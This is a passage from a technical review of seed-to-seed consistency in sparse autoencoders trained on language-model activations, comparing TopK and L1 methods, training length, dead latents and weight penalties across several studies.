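The best $k$ was 20 on Pythia, whose dictionary has 16,384 latents, and 80 on Gemma, whose dictionary has 65,536. This is the same fraction of the dictionary in both cases, about 1/819. Both SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so the average latent fired about 610,000 times in each. With $k = 20$ on Gemma, it would have fired only about 153,000 times. The optimum on Gemma may therefore reflect how much training each latent gets more than any property of the model, such as how many features a typical activation contains. BatchTopK follows the same pattern, with 20 and 80,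 but JumpReLU does not, as its best target was 40 on both models. Longer training on Gemma would test this explanation, because the optimum should move down if latents at $k = 20$ were short of training.

### Choosing $k$ by consistency

For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues used PW-MCC to choose which setting to report. On Pythia this led them to the smallest $k$ available, even though they advise erring on the high side. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is already too low. If that holds for Pythia, choosing $k$ by agreement between seeds would make the problem worse.

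Nobody has shown that this happened. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report agreement between seeds for their low-L0 SAEs, and Song and colleagues have no ground truth on Pythia. Low capacity also doesn't always produce agreement, as Song and colleagues found with a synthetic SAE that had too few latents. The SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* was limited differently, though, because it had enough latents but too few could be active at once.

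A safer procedure chooses $k$ by some other criterion and measures consistency afterwards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose one that needs only a single run, the average absolute cosine between the SAE's own decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder vectors point partly the same way and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the 50-feature model, across five seeds, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The true features in that model are perpendicular, so a correct dictionary scores zero. Features in a language model overlap, and even random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions average about 0.017, so only the L0 at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest is informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that on Gemma-2-2B this L0 matches the one at which SAEs do best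 on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can identify a known concept. Sparse probing is a useful independent check because it relies on labelled data rather than agreement between runs.

Reconstruction error can't replace these checks. It falls steadily as $k$ grows, so it can't be used to find the best $k$. When $k$ is fixed below its true value, the blended dictionary has lower error than the correct one, so two SAEs that reconstruct equally well at the same low $k$ are not necessarily equally good.

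### TopK against the L1 penalty

The clearest conflict in this literature is over the rule that enforces sparsity. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and Gated SAEs both shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at comparable sparsity. Gated SAEs use one pathway, which carries the L1 penalty, to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength. Paulo and Belrose show the gap in a figure but give no percentages. They also cite earlier work by Braun and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of latents were shared between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, although in smaller dictionaries.

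Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared seven types of SAE, including two not yet described here. P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents. Matryoshka BatchTopK trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smaller ones learn more general features. The table gives each type's highest PW-MCC in the sweep and the setting that produced it.

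| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Setting | Gemma-2-2B | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | $k$ = 20 | 0.79 | $k$ = 80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | $k$ = 20 | 0.74 | $k$ = 80 |
| Gated | 0.74 | penalty 0.06 | 0.70 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | $k$ = 20 | 0.58 | $k$ = 80 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | penalty 0.025 | 0.57 | penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | L0 = 40 | 0.74 | L0 = 40 |
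| Standard | 0.47 | penalty 0.06 | 0.57 | penalty 0.03 |

TopK leads on both models, and the standard SAE is last on both, though only narrowly on Gemma. The table doesn't support Song and colleagues' claim that the types that control L0 directly are consistently better than those with an L1 penalty. The Gated SAE uses an L1 penalty and beats Matryoshka BatchTopK on both models. JumpReLU controls L0 and does worse than two of the three L1 types on Pythia. Its jump from 0.49 to 0.74 between the models also shows how much a ranking from one model can change on another.

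Paulo and Belrose measured the 30% overlap on Llama with TopK SAEs, but the 2025 preprint by Song and colleagues attributed it to standard SAEs. This made the two studies look more compatible than they are, because low overlap in standard SAEs would fit the idea that TopK makes SAEs more consistent. The reviewed version still cites the figure but no longer attributes it to standard SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less consistent because it is discontinuous. When a ReLU latent switches off, its strength has already fallen to zero, so the reconstruction changes smoothly. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the weights can replace a strong latent in the top $k$ with another, making the reconstruction jump. They think this may worsen the problem of many local optima. The explanation does not appear in their 2025 preprint, and they did not test it. Their Gated result counts against it,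 because a gate also switches latents on and off abruptly, although it learns through a smooth substitute. On Gemma, the discontinuous TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were all far more consistent than the standard one.

### Why the two studies might disagree

One possible cause is the measure, since Paulo and Belrose's shared fraction depends on the encoder and PW-MCC does not. A type of SAE with good decoder agreement and poor encoder agreement could score better than another type on PW-MCC but worse on the shared fraction. The measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. In Paulo and Belrose's TopK baseline on Pythia, even the latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had a mean similarity of only 0.72, below the 0.82 that Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs averaged over all latents. The latents in Paulo and Belrose's TopK runs therefore seem to be less similar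 across seeds than those in Song and colleagues' runs.

The two comparisons of the sparsity rule used different models. Song and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Pythia and Gemma, while Paulo and Belrose compared the rules only on GPT-2 and didn't state the site in the text. Paulo and Belrose's comparison of MLP outputs with the residual stream on GPT-2 showed that the site can matter. The model plausibly matters too, since JumpReLU's rank changed between Pythia and Gemma.

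Training length could also bias the comparison, since a short run would make TopK look better if L1 SAEs take longer to converge on a dictionary. Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used for their Pythia baseline, and some of Song and colleagues' scores were still rising when training ended. Paulo and Belrose do not state how many tokens they used for the GPT-2 comparison.

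The difference in how decoder length is treated is a less likely cause than it seems. Song and colleagues' standard SAE weights its sparsity penalty by decoder length, whereas Paulo and Belrose describe unit-length decoder vectors as the standard recipe. But rescaling the decoder vectors to length one turns the weighted penalty into an ordinary L1 penalty. Both versions therefore have the same best solutions, and the difference can affect the results only through the path that training takes.

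Dead latents probably explain part of the gap. They score close to chance, and Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more of them than their TopK SAEs did, even though the TopK SAEs had no extra loss term to prevent them. If the remaining latents matched as well as TopK's do, about half of the standard SAE's dictionary would have to be dead to explain the whole gap on Pythia, and about a third on Gemma. Song and colleagues don't report the counts. Paulo and Belrose's measure would also penalize dead latents, so this explanation requires that their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had few.

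Picking the best of six settings by PW-MCC raises every type's score a little through luck, which by itself favours no type. The bigger problem is that the chosen SAEs may not be equally sparse. The TopK SAE on Pythia has 20 active latents, but Song and colleagues give no L0 for the standard SAE they compare it with. If the standard SAE had many more active latents, part of TopK's advantage would come from its sparsity level. On Pythia the standard SAE did best at the strongest penalty in the sweep, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. On Gemma its best penalty was in the middle of the range and TopK still led by 0.22, so the limited range can't explain TopK's lead there.

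### An experiment that could settle it

The easiest test is to compute PW-MCC for the GPT-2 SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained and published, which requires no new training. If TopK scores higher than ReLU, the choice of measure explains the conflict. If ReLU still scores higher, the cause is in the models or the training.

To find that cause, researchers could train standard and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, at the same site and with the same width, data and starting weights. They would train at least five seeds of each, tuning the L1 penalty so that the standard SAE's L0 matched its TopK counterpart's, at perhaps 20, 40 and 80 active latents. Comparing SAEs saved at 500 million and 8 billion tokens would show whether the ranking changes with training length. If the ranking differs between GPT-2 and Pythia, the model matters. If TopK's lead on Pythia disappears once L0 is equal,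 Song and colleagues mostly measured the effect of sparsity. If it disappears only when dead latents are excluded, the standard SAE's problem is unused capacity. If TopK still leads in all these comparisons, that would be good evidence that the TopK rule itself makes dictionaries more consistent on Pythia.

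## How long training runs

An SAE's reconstruction error usually levels off early in training, when two runs with different seeds can still have very different dictionaries. Further training often brings the dictionaries closer together. How close they get depends on whether one dictionary fits the data better than the others.

### Why decoder vectors settle late

The reconstruction error gives most weight to latents that fire often and strongly, while PW-MCC and MMCS count every latent equally. Suppose a feature with direction $u$ and strength $s$ occurs in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, and its latent's decoder vector is at an angle $\theta$ to $u$. Even with the best possible activation strength, the latent leaves an expected squared error of

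$$p\,s^2 \sin^2\theta$$

The slope of this error with respect to $\theta$ is $p\,s^2 \sin 2\theta$. Under plain gradient descent, a small angle shrinks at a rate proportional to $p\,s^2$, so a latent that fires a hundredth as often needs a hundred times as many steps to converge. The Adam optimizer narrows this gap by scaling up small gradients, but a rare latent still has fewer examples to learn from.

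Suppose half of a dictionary's latents fire a hundred times less often than the other half, with equal strengths and little overlap between directions. The common latents have reached their final directions, but each rare latent is still 45 degrees from its own. The rare latents account for about 1% of the total squared activity, so finishing their training would lower the error by only 0.5% of that total, which would barely show on a plot of the loss. But if their deviations in two runs are unrelated, matched rare latents have a cosine of only about 0.5, and finishing the training would raise PW-MCC from 0.75 to 1.

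This example assumes that each latent has one best direction. If several dictionaries reconstruct equally well, or a run has stalled in a poor solution, longer training won't raise consistency much, and it should level off below 1.

### Tokens, steps, passes and the learning rate

Runs on the same number of tokens can take very different numbers of steps, depending on the batch size. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives a batch size of 2,048 activations, so 500 million tokens take about 244,000 steps. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 32,768, so a billion tokens took only about 30,500 steps.

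The sparsity level $k$ and the width $n$ matter too, because the average latent fires on only $k/n$ of the tokens and learns mainly from those. The average latent fired about 7.8 million times in Paulo and Belrose's baseline run of 8 billion tokens, and also in Lim and colleagues' run of 1 billion tokens with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, so by this measure the two runs were equally long.

Some recipes store a fixed set of activations and train on it for many passes, or epochs, which saves running the language model again. Others train "online", including the one in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Its code draws random batches from a buffer of 500,000 tokens, refills the buffer when it is half empty and never repeats a token. The difference matters most for rare features. A feature that occurs once per million tokens has about five examples in a store of 5 million. After 100 epochs,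 its latent has received about 500 updates, all from the same five examples. Two runs might then agree on a direction that fits those examples but not the feature in general.

The learning rate also affects the shape of a consistency curve. At a constant rate, each batch keeps moving the decoder vectors, so they hover near their final directions instead of reaching them. If matching vectors from two runs each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same final direction and their deviations are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about 0.90. Lowering the rate near the end of training removes much of this scatter and can raise consistency without new data. But it also slows vectors that are still far from their final directions, so the curve may flatten just because the rate has dropped.

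For this reason, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a complete short run. Lim and colleagues compared checkpoints, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained a separate set of SAEs for each number of tokens. Both groups used the same data order for all seeds, as did Paulo and Belrose. Some of the scatter may therefore be common to all runs, and Lim and colleagues expect this made their seeds easier to match.

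### Consistency after reconstruction has levelled off

Liu found the widest gap between the loss and consistency curves, in SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when decoders from different seeds agreed no more than random dictionaries would. The MMCS of the TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

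The runs evidently needed more updates, not new data, because every epoch repeats the same activations. If the task takes two numbers, as modular addition does, it has only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, which is few enough to store them all. A language model's inputs are far more varied, so the 1,000-epoch figure doesn't apply to a stored sample of text.

Liu also tested three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. On layer 21 of the largest, dictionary widths ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many dimensions they really fill. With enough training, every width reached an MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times the null, and agreement between runs no longer seemed to depend on a threshold in the ratio of width to effective rank.

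This supports the suspicion that agreement drops with width partly because training stops too early. It doesn't overturn Paulo and Belrose's result, though. The effective rank cannot exceed the model's 1,024 dimensions, so Liu's widest dictionary had at most about 10,000 latents, while Paulo and Belrose's had 131,000. Liu's runs also didn't agree closely, since a score of 4.7 times the null is a raw MMCS of at most about 0.6 at these sizes.

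With training fixed at a billion tokens, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of SAE width on consistency differed between two models. They call a latent stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. On layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share barely changed when the SAE grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, falling from 45% to 43%. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change cut the stable share from 51% to 32% and raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%. Training the wide Pythia SAEs for longer would show whether they just needed more training.

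Lim and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders from three seeds on Pythia-70M at six checkpoints, from 50 million to a billion training tokens. They counted a latent as stable if each of the other two runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share of stable latents rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, ending at 64% for $k = 64$ and 56% for $k = 128$.

With $k = 256$, the stable share stayed near zero throughout training and ended at 3.4%. Too little training probably isn't the reason, since the average latent fires four times as often as with $k = 64$. Although 69% of the latents never fired, only about 16% of those that did were stable. 256 is also the largest $k$ at which sparse codes can be unique in this model's 512 dimensions, even for a generic dictionary, so longer training may have had almost nothing to converge on.

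### The part that longer training doesn't remove

Gerasimov and colleagues did the longest runs, training TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, or roughly 1,300 latents. The paper reports the share at 1 billion tokens as 9.8% in one table and 8.0% in another, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens may have barely reduced it.

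The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Since the unstable share was flat by then, the gain must have come from latents that already recurred in some runs. Longer training made these latents recur in nearly all runs, but most latents that were unique to one run stayed unique.

These runs help show whether rare latents agree less because of too little training or too little capacity. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. At 0.18%, a latent fires 18 million times in 10 billion tokens, more than twice as often as the average latent in Lim and colleagues' $k = 64$ runs. The average unstable latent therefore had enough examples, although the rarest may not have. Either too little capacity or the existence of several equally good sets of directions could explain the plateau.

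The overlap Paulo and Belrose measured also rose with training, but was only 42% after 8 billion tokens. Some of Song and colleagues' scores were still rising when training ended, so their ranking of SAE types might change in longer runs.

### Where more data stops helping

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs by training four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. They made the smaller datasets by keeping a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations that the language model produced.

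Good reconstruction needed little training data. The measure of reconstruction was loss recovered, which is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, loss recovered was 0.979 after training on 5 million activations, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 for the reference.

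The latents themselves took much longer to match. Using Paulo and Belrose's rule for a shared latent, Ghosh and colleagues found these percentages in common with the reference:

| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
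| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The shared fraction shows no diminishing returns per doubling of the data, despite the paper's title. In all six rows, doubling the data from 25 to 50 million raised the shared fraction by more than the average earlier doubling did. It was still rising at 50 million, and the study tested no amount of data between that and the reference.

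However, the table doesn't measure agreement between seeds. Each comparison is between a small run and a large one, and the paper doesn't say whether they started from different weights. Its examples suggest they did not, because two of the three matched pairs it describes have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 1507 with latent 1507. In independently initialized dictionaries of 16,384 latents, that would happen in about one of every 16,000 pairs. If the runs shared their starting weights, some of the agreement may come from those weights, and a second run with all the data in the same order would match the reference perfectly. In that case, the rising percentages can't show where agreement between different seeds would level off.

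It is also unclear whether the study varied the number of optimization steps or only the amount of distinct data. According to the paper, the number of steps stayed fixed and training used each selected activation once. These cannot both be true at the stated batch size, since 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches. Judging by the sparsity of the ReLU SAEs, the 5-million run probably took far more steps than that, by reusing activations or using smaller batches. The L1 penalty reaches full strength after 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with about half of it. On Gemma, halving the penalty from 0.06 to 0.03 in full-length runs raises the number of active latents from 84 to 271, but the 5-million run with a penalty of 0.06 had 83. If that run took as many steps as the reference with full batches, it would have used each activation about 100 times, and its low overlap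 would show that repetition is a poor substitute for new data.

The ReLU SAEs match their reference better than the BatchTopK SAEs in every comparison, but the gap narrows with more training data, from 26 percentage points to 18 on Gemma. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU. The results here are weak evidence that short training doesn't explain that finding, since ReLU's lead is largest at the smallest training budgets.

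Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, a run on a fixed fraction of the data and a run on all of it converge to the same dictionary. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. These are the assumptions most in doubt for SAEs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data will make SAEs more consistent across seeds.

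### Agreement on when latents fire

Decoder agreement can improve before the latents behave alike. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* both report the lag, but they seem to describe the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Such a lag can matter a lot. Suppose two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.9 and their strengths have a cosine of 0.7 across tokens. By the bound that follows from Li's measure, the squared difference between their contributions is at least 60% of the first latent's squared contribution. So if a run is stopped when its decoder score flattens, some of its latents could still fire on noticeably different inputs from their partners in another run.

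The lag can be temporary. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another seed after a billion tokens of training. The median correlation was 0.90 for both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. The comparison covers only latents that had already passed the 0.7 cutoff and doesn't test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model.

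### Deciding when to stop

Once the reconstruction curve is flat, more training will do little for reconstruction. A flat curve does not guarantee any consistency across seeds, since consistency in Liu's runs was at chance level when the loss had already levelled off. Training on 50 million activations may be enough for someone who only needs good reconstructions, but someone who wants to name and study individual latents needs to know whether they would recur with a different seed.

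The direct way to check whether training has run long enough is to train a second seed, save both runs at intervals and plot their PW-MCC alongside the loss. If PW-MCC is still rising, training should continue. The learning rate should stay constant for this comparison, because PW-MCC can flatten when the rate falls.

Another check takes less compute because it needs only one run. It compares each decoder vector with its own earlier checkpoint to measure how far the vector has turned since the loss levelled off. If many vectors are still turning steadily, the dictionary hasn't converged. If they have stopped, more training is unlikely to change it much, but another seed may have converged to a different dictionary.

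Longer training can also worsen feature absorption. For Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the mean absorption score was 0.098 higher after 500 million activations than after 5 million.

If PW-MCC levels off well below 1 while the learning rate is still high, changing the sparsity level is probably a better use of compute than training on more tokens. With one billion training tokens in both cases, Lim and colleagues' stable share was 3% at $k = 256$ and 64% at $k = 64$. However, a $k$ that is too small can make runs agree on blended features.

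## Dead latents and weight penalties

Dead latents waste capacity and distort consistency scores, which usually include them, so most training recipes try to prevent or revive them. A penalty on the SAE's weights can instead kill more latents. On one small language model, it killed about 90% of the dictionary, and the remaining latents agreed across seeds far better than the full dictionary had.

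The number of latents counted as dead depends on the cutoff. Lim and colleagues report that 16% of live latents are stable at $k = 256$, but they count only latents that fired at least 100 times in a sample of 1.31 million tokens. Including every latent that fired at all lowers the share to about 11%. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* found no completely dead latents, only the large group that fired very rarely, 95% of which fired together on a single input.

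### How latents die

A latent that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from that input. If it is inactive on every input, its encoder and decoder vectors stop changing, and it can fire again only if other parts of the SAE change. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can be inactive on every input. With ReLU, a latent is dead if its value before the nonlinearity is negative on every input. With TopK, a latent can have positive values and still be dead, because at least $k$ others always exceed it.

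An L1 penalty can cause a latent to die during training. When a latent fires, increasing its strength lowers the squared error at a rate of $2\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If the second rate is higher on nearly all the inputs that make the latent fire, training shrinks its strength until it stops firing. A latent with an unhelpful starting direction can die this way before it learns anything.

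Many latents can also be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK SAEs on many models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the mean activation $\mu$. With zero biases, a latent with a random encoder vector computes

$$e_i \cdot x = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. It varies between latents with a standard deviation proportional to $\|\mu\|$, while the second term varies between inputs with one roughly proportional to $\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the activation's entries. If the first term is so negative that no input's second term can offset it, the latent never fires. Let $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$ and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. The expected dead fraction with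 ReLU is then

$$\Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $C$ is the number of standard deviations that the largest of the inputs typically reaches, about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. Almost no latents are dead at $\gamma = 1$, about 30% are at $\gamma = 8$, and the fraction approaches half as $\gamma$ grows. TopK is harsher. When $\gamma$ is very large, the $k$ latents best aligned with the mean win on every input, which leaves 99.2% of the dictionary dead for $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the starting death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

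GPT-2 and the Pythia models have a low $\gamma$, so this cause probably explains little of why SAEs trained on them differ between seeds. Dead latents in these SAEs more likely come from training itself. Simon and colleagues note that high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can kill latents even when all start alive.

### Remedies

The early remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Later methods instead create a gradient for dead latents. AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, asks them to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed. For a set $D$ of the dead latents with the largest values on an input, it adds the loss

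$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \Bigl\|(x - \hat{x}) - \sum_{j \in D} z_j v_j \Bigr\|_2^2$$

multiplied by a small coefficient. Lim and colleagues use 512 latents and a coefficient of 1/32.

Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and tied initialization on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. They credit the combination with most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. Simon and colleagues saw a similar spike on synthetic data and explain it as a side effect of competition. As the strongest latents shrink, other latents enter the top $k$, but some of the shrinking latents fall below zero and die.

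AuxK applies ReLU to the dead latents too, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose value is negative on every input. Only a change in the offset $b$ can revive such a latent, and learning a large mean takes a long time. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic runs with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps. To prevent this, they start $b$ at the centre of the activations, as Gao and colleagues' recipe already does. On a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of the latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none when $b$ started at the centre.

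Centring also improved the surviving latents. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the mean maximum cosine similarity with the true features rose from 0.38 to 0.97. Simon and colleagues don't report agreement between seeds. If the errors of different runs are unrelated, though, a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features implies a similarity of about 0.94 between runs.

Centring the activations doesn't always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance, so TopK selects only latents aligned with those directions. About 58% of the latents were still dead after training with centring. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component has equal variance removed the dead latents.

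Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the L1 penalty itself. When decoder vectors overlap strongly, a small change in the input can greatly change the best sparse code, and they argue that a one-layer encoder cannot learn such an unstable mapping. Their adaptive elastic net SAE adds a squared (L2) penalty on latent activations, which makes the best code change more smoothly, and adjusts each latent's L1 penalty according to how active that latent has been.

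The results are mixed. On Pythia-70M with about 32 active latents, 1.3% of the elastic net SAE's latents were dead, compared with 13.9% for TopK. With about 16 active latents, TopK did better, at 2.3% against 6.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B with about 32 active latents, the dead share fell from 88% to 55%, but explained variance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.20. None of these SAEs used AuxK. Lim and colleagues used both AuxK and tied initialization for their TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M, and at $k = 64$ only 0.17% of the latents never fired. The elastic net may therefore offer little over the usual remedies on a small model.

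Chaudhry and colleagues' explanation of why the method works is also doubtful. They say the adaptive part penalizes highly active latents more, but their formula gives those latents the smallest L1 penalty and inactive ones the largest. The squared penalty does penalize highly active latents more, so it is more likely to be why the method works.

It is still unclear whether any of these remedies makes runs agree more. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't compare dictionaries across seeds, and Lim and colleagues used AuxK in every run, so they had no runs without it for comparison. Reviving a latent should help somewhat, since even the rarest latents in Song and colleagues' runs matched far better than chance. But revived latents learn what the rest of the dictionary missed, and they may learn different features in different runs.

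### What dead latents do to a score

A dead latent usually keeps a decoder vector close to its random starting direction. When two runs start from different weights, dead latents therefore match at about chance level. If a fraction $\delta$ of each dictionary is dead and the dead latents are matched with each other, the mean similarity is

$$\delta\, s_{\text{dead}} + (1 - \delta)\, s_{\text{alive}}$$

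If 40% of latents are dead with a similarity of 0.1 and the rest have a similarity of 0.85, the mean is $0.04 + 0.51 = 0.55$. A dictionary with no dead latents could have the same mean if every pair matched poorly. The dictionary with dead latents is more useful, because 60% of its labels would carry over to the other run.

Excluding dead latents gives a mean similarity of 0.85, which better describes the usable part of the dictionary. But a training recipe can also raise this score by killing latents that match poorly across seeds. An SAE that keeps only a tenth of its latents alive, with a mean similarity of 0.9, would score higher than one that keeps them all alive at 0.85. The score for alive latents should therefore be reported with the number of alive latents.

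If both runs start from the same weights, dead latents raise the score instead, as frozen decoders do. If 40% of the dictionary were dead from the start in both runs and the other latents averaged 0.4, the mean score would be 0.64.

### The resampling spike

Liu found that resampling can produce high agreement that later disappears. In SAEs on the small modular-arithmetic transformer, resampling raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times the random-dictionary null. With further training, MMCS fell below the baseline without resampling. Liu calls the spike a "phantom consistency artifact" and attributes it to training dynamics rather than learned structure.

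This explanation of how resampling could do this is an inference. Two runs with different seeds usually share training data and a resampling rule. Neither reconstructs much early in training, so the worst-reconstructed inputs may be largely the same in both. If each run points its dead latents at those inputs, the two dictionaries receive many nearly identical vectors at once. Resampling would then act like a shared initialization partway through training. MMCS is especially easy to inflate this way because many latents can share one nearest neighbour.

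For this to explain the whole spike, resampling must have replaced most of the dictionary. Even if every replaced latent had a perfect match and the others were at the null of 0.30, reaching 0.888 would take a replaced share of

$$\frac{0.888 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} = 0.84$$

The share could be smaller if the other latents already agreed better than chance.

Further training could erase the agreement because an input usually contains several features. A latent that starts as a copy of the input has to move toward one of them or some blend, depending on what the other latents already cover, which differs between seeds. It is less clear why the runs ended below the baseline. Repeated resets may have interrupted latents that were still learning, or the copied inputs may have been poor starting points.

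One test would be to draw each run's resampling inputs from a different half of the data. If shared inputs cause the spike, it should shrink. Checking whether matched latents fire on the same inputs would also help, since *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that activation measures can lag behind decoder agreement. Whatever causes the spike, a consistency score taken soon after resampling is unreliable.

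### An L2 weight penalty on Pythia-70M

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the largest improvement in consistency from a single change to the loss. After a small experiment on handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the layer-3 residual stream of Pythia-70M. They added $10^{-4}$ times the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. All the SAEs had tied initialization, and their decoder vectors were kept at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder.

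They compared three seeds with and without the penalty at $k$ = 40, 80, 150 and 320. The improvement appeared at every sparsity level:

| Measure | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly shared, among alive latents | Under 2% | About 35% |
| MMCS, among alive latents | At most 0.32 | About 0.7 |
| Decoder similarity above 0.7 | Under 10% | About 50% |
| Alive latents at $k = 40$ | 16,384 | 1,699 |

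The percentages in the first row are shares of dictionaries that differ in size, as the last row shows. At $k = 40$, 2% of 16,384 is 328 latents, while 35% of 1,699 is about 595. The shared percentage rose at least 17-fold, but the number of shared latents may have only roughly doubled. Most of the rise in the percentage comes from dividing by a dictionary about a tenth as large.

The smaller denominator can't explain the whole gain. The unpenalized SAE has fewer than 328 shared latents. Even if all of them were among its best 1,699, they would make up at most 19% of that group, well below 35%. The surviving latents also trained on more examples. With 40 active latents per token, the average latent fires on 0.24% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 and on 2.4% in one of 1,699. Longer training tends to raise agreement, so this tenfold increase in examples per latent could account for some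 of the remaining gain.

Jedryszek and Crook's definition of "alive" also favours the penalized SAE. It depends on the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, not on whether the latent fires. If the encoder and decoder start tied, a latent that never fires and has no weight penalty keeps a cosine of 1 and counts as alive. The penalty shrinks such a latent's encoder vector toward zero, which removes it from the count. If the unpenalized SAE has many latents that never fire, its 2% is too low by comparison.

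### Why such a small penalty kills latents

A weight penalty shrinks every latent's weights at every training step, while the reconstruction loss can counteract this only when the latent fires. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a shorter encoder vector is also less likely to be among the top k, so it fires less often and the reconstruction loss counteracts even less of the shrinkage.

Adam may make this much worse because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a latent stops firing, the penalty becomes its only source of gradient, and Adam scales that gradient up to a normal step no matter how small the penalty is. An encoder vector of length one in 512 dimensions has entries of about 0.044. At a learning rate of 0.0003, they would reach zero in about 150 steps once Adam's averages had adjusted. A latent that was only temporarily inactive could then never come back.

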